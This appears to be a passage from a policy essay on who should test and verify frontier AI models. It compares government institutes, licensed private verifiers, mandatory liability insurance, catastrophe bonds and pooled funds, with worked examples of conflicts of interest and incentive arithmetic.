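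Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants its country's AI companies to win customers abroad has an interest in their scoring well. It may also use testing to control model releases. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that a 2026 executive order on cybersecurity and AI created a nominally voluntary testing programme that was compulsory in practice. By his account, the US administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. He says nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

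Ball has proposed a private alternative, so he isn't a neutral critic. Published criteria would address much of his complaint. As another safeguard, the institute could report what a model can do while a different body decides whether the developer may release it. That would remove some of the political pressure on the people running the tests.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

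Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed the idea of regulatory markets with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the version described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses several private regulators. Developers buy these regulators' services. Each regulator chooses its own methods and can lose its licence if it fails to show that they achieve the government's outcomes.

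The main attraction of private ownership is that firms competing for business may develop new methods faster than a ministry would. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) points out that regulators of medicines and cars can draw on long experience, while many of the methods needed to predict and control AI don't exist yet.

In Fathom's version, described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers opt in to verification to earn a trusted mark and clearer legal treatment. Fathom's Washington Examiner article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares verification to a crash test. Unlike a crash test, which examines the product, the Illinois audits examine whether a developer kept its promises. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed verifier every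 six months.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the legal think tank LawAI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these schemes. The licence may not prevent this problem. Kalkar and colleagues recount that the rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were officially recognised, and that a bank that couldn't get the grade it wanted from one agency could go to another.

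Ball has proposed shielding certified developers from some lawsuits, and has cited FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, as a success. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether FINRA is a good precedent for competing certifiers. Most American brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, so they can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

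Supporters can reply that a verifier that lets dangerous models through will lose its licence, which works for frequent harms but less well for rare disasters. Suppose a careful verifier keeps the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year and a careless one lets it rise to 1%. After ten years, the careless verifier still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the careful one, so the government would usually see no difference between them.

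Licensing can also exclude incompetent firms, even if it doesn't make the rest independent. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which evaluators are competent, and that he would build an accreditation system before anything else.

A government that pays the verifiers itself could still create the wrong incentives. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a market with 50 private regulators and 50 developers. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, and the developers see its decision before choosing whether to take care.

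Suppose good testing costs $1 million per developer and deters violations. If the government pays regulators $2 million for each violation they catch, a regulator that tests well has none to catch and loses $1 million, while a careless regulator spends nothing and breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing in testing, and developers become careless. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless it misses something it should have found. With the same $2 million fee, the good regulator makes $1 million, and the careless one loses its fee.

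In practice the government won't discover every miss. If it discovers a share q of them, the careless regulator earns an average of $2 million × (1 − q). Good testing pays better only if q is more than one half, so the government needs enough skill to find more than half of what a careless regulator missed. With that much skill, it might be able to do much of the testing itself.

### Making the grader pay for its mistakes

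LawAI proposes that the law require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to judge how dangerous Ostrey's model is before setting a price, and would lose its own money if it judged badly.

Suppose Ostrey must have $1 billion of insurance cover. An insurer estimates a 1% chance of a full claim each year, which is an expected cost of $10 million, and charges $13 million. If the true chance is 3%, the insurer loses an average of $17 million a year. If it overestimates the risk and charges $33 million, Ostrey will go to a competitor. Both mistakes are expensive for the insurer. A verifier that collects a $500,000 fee, by contrast, pays nothing when its finding is wrong, unless someone can sue it.

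Insurers may also care about harms that their customers would ignore. Another LawAI article gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbours too. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by writers from AIUC, argues that insurers have a reason to measure AI's risks accurately because they also want AI to spread, which gives them a new market.

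The argument is weaker for the worst disasters. An insurer with a $1 billion limit loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to give the larger one special attention. Claims may also be too rare to hold anyone accountable. At a 3% yearly risk, there is about a 74% chance of ten years without a claim. In that case, the manager who set the price at $13 million would seem to have judged well, and might have retired by the time a claim came.

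Insurers usually cope with uncertainty by selling many policies. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, an online post, illustrates this with an insurer that has no reserves and sells flood policies for £100 each, each with a 10% chance of a £600 claim. If it sells ten policies, two claims would bankrupt it, and the chance of at least two is about 26%. If it sells 100, it would take 17 claims, and the chance falls to about 2%. (The post gives 0.2%, which is the chance of 20 or more.) Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and one attack could hit several of them at once, so an insurer of frontier developers would look more like the insurer with ten policies.

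AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but they can lose the money if a defined disaster happens. This makes it more likely that someone can pay for the damage. But somebody still has to tell the investors how likely the disaster is, and if Ostrey hires that person, the original conflict of interest returns.

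Existing insurers don't seem eager to take on the job. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never built a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it. A law could give AI insurers the right to inspect. It would also have to stop developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary and require insurers to hold enough money to pay a large claim.

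AIUC has written a standard for AI products, certifies companies against it and offers insurance for when something goes wrong. One of its founders, Rune Kvist, joined Anthropic as an early product hire in 2022, according to Upstarts Media. An easy standard would help AIUC sell more certificates and policies, but it would also lead to more claims. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. If it earned a 20% commission on a $1 million premium and other insurers covered all the losses, it would make $200,000 whether or not the policy led to claims, and would have much the same incentives as a verifier paid by the developer.

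If AIUC paid the claims, it would have good reason to write strict rules about the harms it covers, but less reason to write any about the harms it excludes. A member of the public who saw the certificate might not know which harms were excluded.

The research on this idea has ties to the industry too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists an AIUC email address for its author, though it states that AIUC didn't fund the research.

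### Matching the owner to the task

Thurnherr and colleagues ask who should develop each test and compare four arrangements: a government institute does it alone, the institute works with contractors, outside groups do it with grants, or the AI developer does it. They avoid naming one best owner. The team includes people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute, all of which could receive such work.

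The paper has eight numbered criteria, although its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk and four the testing method. The next table applies them to a public comparison of chatbots and to a test of whether a model could give detailed help with an advanced biological weapon.

| Criterion | Comparison of chatbots | Biological weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Common | Very rare |
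| Sensitive information | Little | Probably classified |
| Urgency | New models every few months | High if no good test exists |
| Need for incentives to prevent harm | Moderate | Extreme |
| Access to the model | The product on sale | The model's internal workings |
| Cost | Moderate, but repeated often | High |
| Expertise in the method | Fairly common | Rare |
| Ease of checking the work | High, since others can rerun it | Low for outsiders |

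The first step in sorting candidates is to remove any who lack the skill, money, access or security clearance to do the work. The second is to compare the rest by how fast they can produce a good test and how independent they are. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, the paper considers whether a public body could detect a bad test and how long that would take.

Almost everyone in this debate passes the first step for the chatbot comparison, including Tarnbrook, universities and consumer groups. In the second step, Tarnbrook does well on speed and badly on independence, but anyone can buy the same chatbots and check its work. A mistake would also do limited harm, such as leading a hospital to choose a somewhat worse product. A subscriber-funded rater that takes no money from developers would probably be the best owner if enough readers paid. Tarnbrook would be a reasonable second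 choice if outsiders checked a sample of its work.

For the weapons test, the first step rules out nearly every candidate. Tarnbrook has no classified information and can't see inside Ostrey's model. Ostrey can, but few outsiders could tell whether it had written an easy test. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should develop this kind of test themselves. That still carries the political risks Ball describes, but the alternatives are worse in this case.

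The answer can change with small changes in the task. The paper recommends paying several outside groups to develop tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or helps people make biological weapons with unclassified information. It also suggests that developers might be required to produce some tests that others can verify. A pooled fund would suit both cases, because it could pay several groups without letting Ostrey choose any of them.

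The paper is about who writes a test. Neither the test's writer nor the owner of the evidence has to run the test or publish the score. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the facts needed to judge a developer's risks, and the developer to report the rest. Tarnbrook could therefore stop grading Ostrey and instead, with Ostrey's consent, supply its monitoring records to a government institute or an evaluator paid by a pooled fund. It would keep the $3 million contract but lose the publicity from the ranking.
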